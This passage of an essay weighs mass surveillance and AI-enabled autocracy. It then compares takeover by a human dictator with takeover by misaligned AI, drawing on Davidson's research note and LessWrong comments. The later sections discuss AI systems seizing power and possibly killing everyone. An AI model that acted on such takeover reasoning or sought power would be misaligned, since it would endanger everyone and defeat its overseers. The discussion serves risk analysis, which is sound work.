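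Narrower measures may be enough. Bostrom himself suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA, so that nobody else needs a machine to make it. Governments could also check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* makes a similar case for moderate policing and points out that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons. Such measures leave most people's private lives alone. Bostrom warns that they cover only some dangers and might work only for a time. He is right, but that is a weak reason to give up everyone's privacy before anyone has identified a danger that narrower measures can't contain.

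The people in control may also become the danger. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a global surveillance state would crush dissent to stay in power, suppress useful inventions that might strengthen its rivals, and want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself. Governments have killed vast numbers of their own people, far more than any lone attacker has. The argument makes repression sound more inevitable than it is, since a state could search for weapons and still hold elections. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* more cautiously concludes that worldwide surveillance isn't a good idea as things stand, partly because it could lead to totalitarian lock-in.

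Bostrom responds by proposing to divide control of the system so that it works only with the permission of several independent bodies and reveals only what each decision requires. He adds that a careful project in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one during a crisis. But he leaves open how likely these safeguards are to work, and people would have to rely on them for as long as the system existed.

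Even if both arguments succeeded, they would do little to justify the AI autocracy. Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only what almost everyone condemns, such as preparing to destroy a city. Huemer says he isn't arguing for a ban on criticizing the government. The AI autocracy stops peaceful protests and leaves its ruler unwatched. If a few people in every million would cause mass destruction, one of its rulers might be such a person, and nobody could stop him.

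### Human dictators and misaligned AI

Some heads of AI companies have also warned about dictatorship. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in "Three Observations" (February 2025) that the likely alternative to empowering individuals was that authoritarian governments would use AI to control their people through mass surveillance. In "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders and are limited by how inhumane those people are willing to be, but that an autocracy that ruled with AI would not have this limit. He suggested that mass surveillance with powerful AI should perhaps count as a crime against humanity.

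Altman and Amodei both run companies that sell AI, and fear of foreign autocrats can help American companies, for example by building support for keeping advanced chips from Chinese competitors. But Amodei also named AI companies, implicitly including his own, among those who might misuse AI to seize power.

Another possible catastrophe is a takeover by misaligned AI, which doesn't share its makers' goals. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares this with a takeover by one person or a small group. In what he calls a rough research note, he leans towards thinking the human takeover would be worse.

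Davidson argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in people, while developers try to reward AI systems for being helpful and honest, and can monitor them far more closely than society monitors people. Someone who would seize the world is also likely to be more self-obsessed and ruthless than average. People sometimes want revenge or enjoy hurting others, which an AI system with strange goals probably wouldn't. Davidson also expects an AI system capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a dictator who followed AI advice might avoid them too.

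Davidson also gives reasons why an AI takeover might be worse than a human dictatorship. If AI seized power, its training must have failed in some important way, so the good behavior of today's systems is poor evidence of how that AI would act. We know roughly what people value, such as friendship, love and happiness, whereas an AI might fill the future with something worthless to anyone. Companies may increasingly train AI on automated tasks such as programming, which reward productivity more than kindness. A human dictator who already had everything might have little reason to mistreat people.

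In reply, Davidson suggests that training might fail to stop an AI system from seizing power but still give it fairly good values. When *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled that several people there had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

Davidson mainly asks how well the winner would use the future, rather than what would happen to people alive now. A misaligned AI system might kill everyone because it had no use for them. A dictator would probably keep most people alive, if only because he would want people to rule. Anyone who thinks that killing is worse than control, or that life under the dictator would be worth living, therefore has a strong reason to prefer him to the AI. Davidson's conclusion is more persuasive if a vengeful or sadistic ruler might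 make people's lives worse than death and AI would let him do so forever.

The two kinds of takeover may also be hard to separate. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a person who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself. He would have to trust the AI to take over for him, and he couldn't easily use people to control it. Without human helpers, he wouldn't have to worry about people refusing his orders, but he would also lose any protection they might have given him against the AI.
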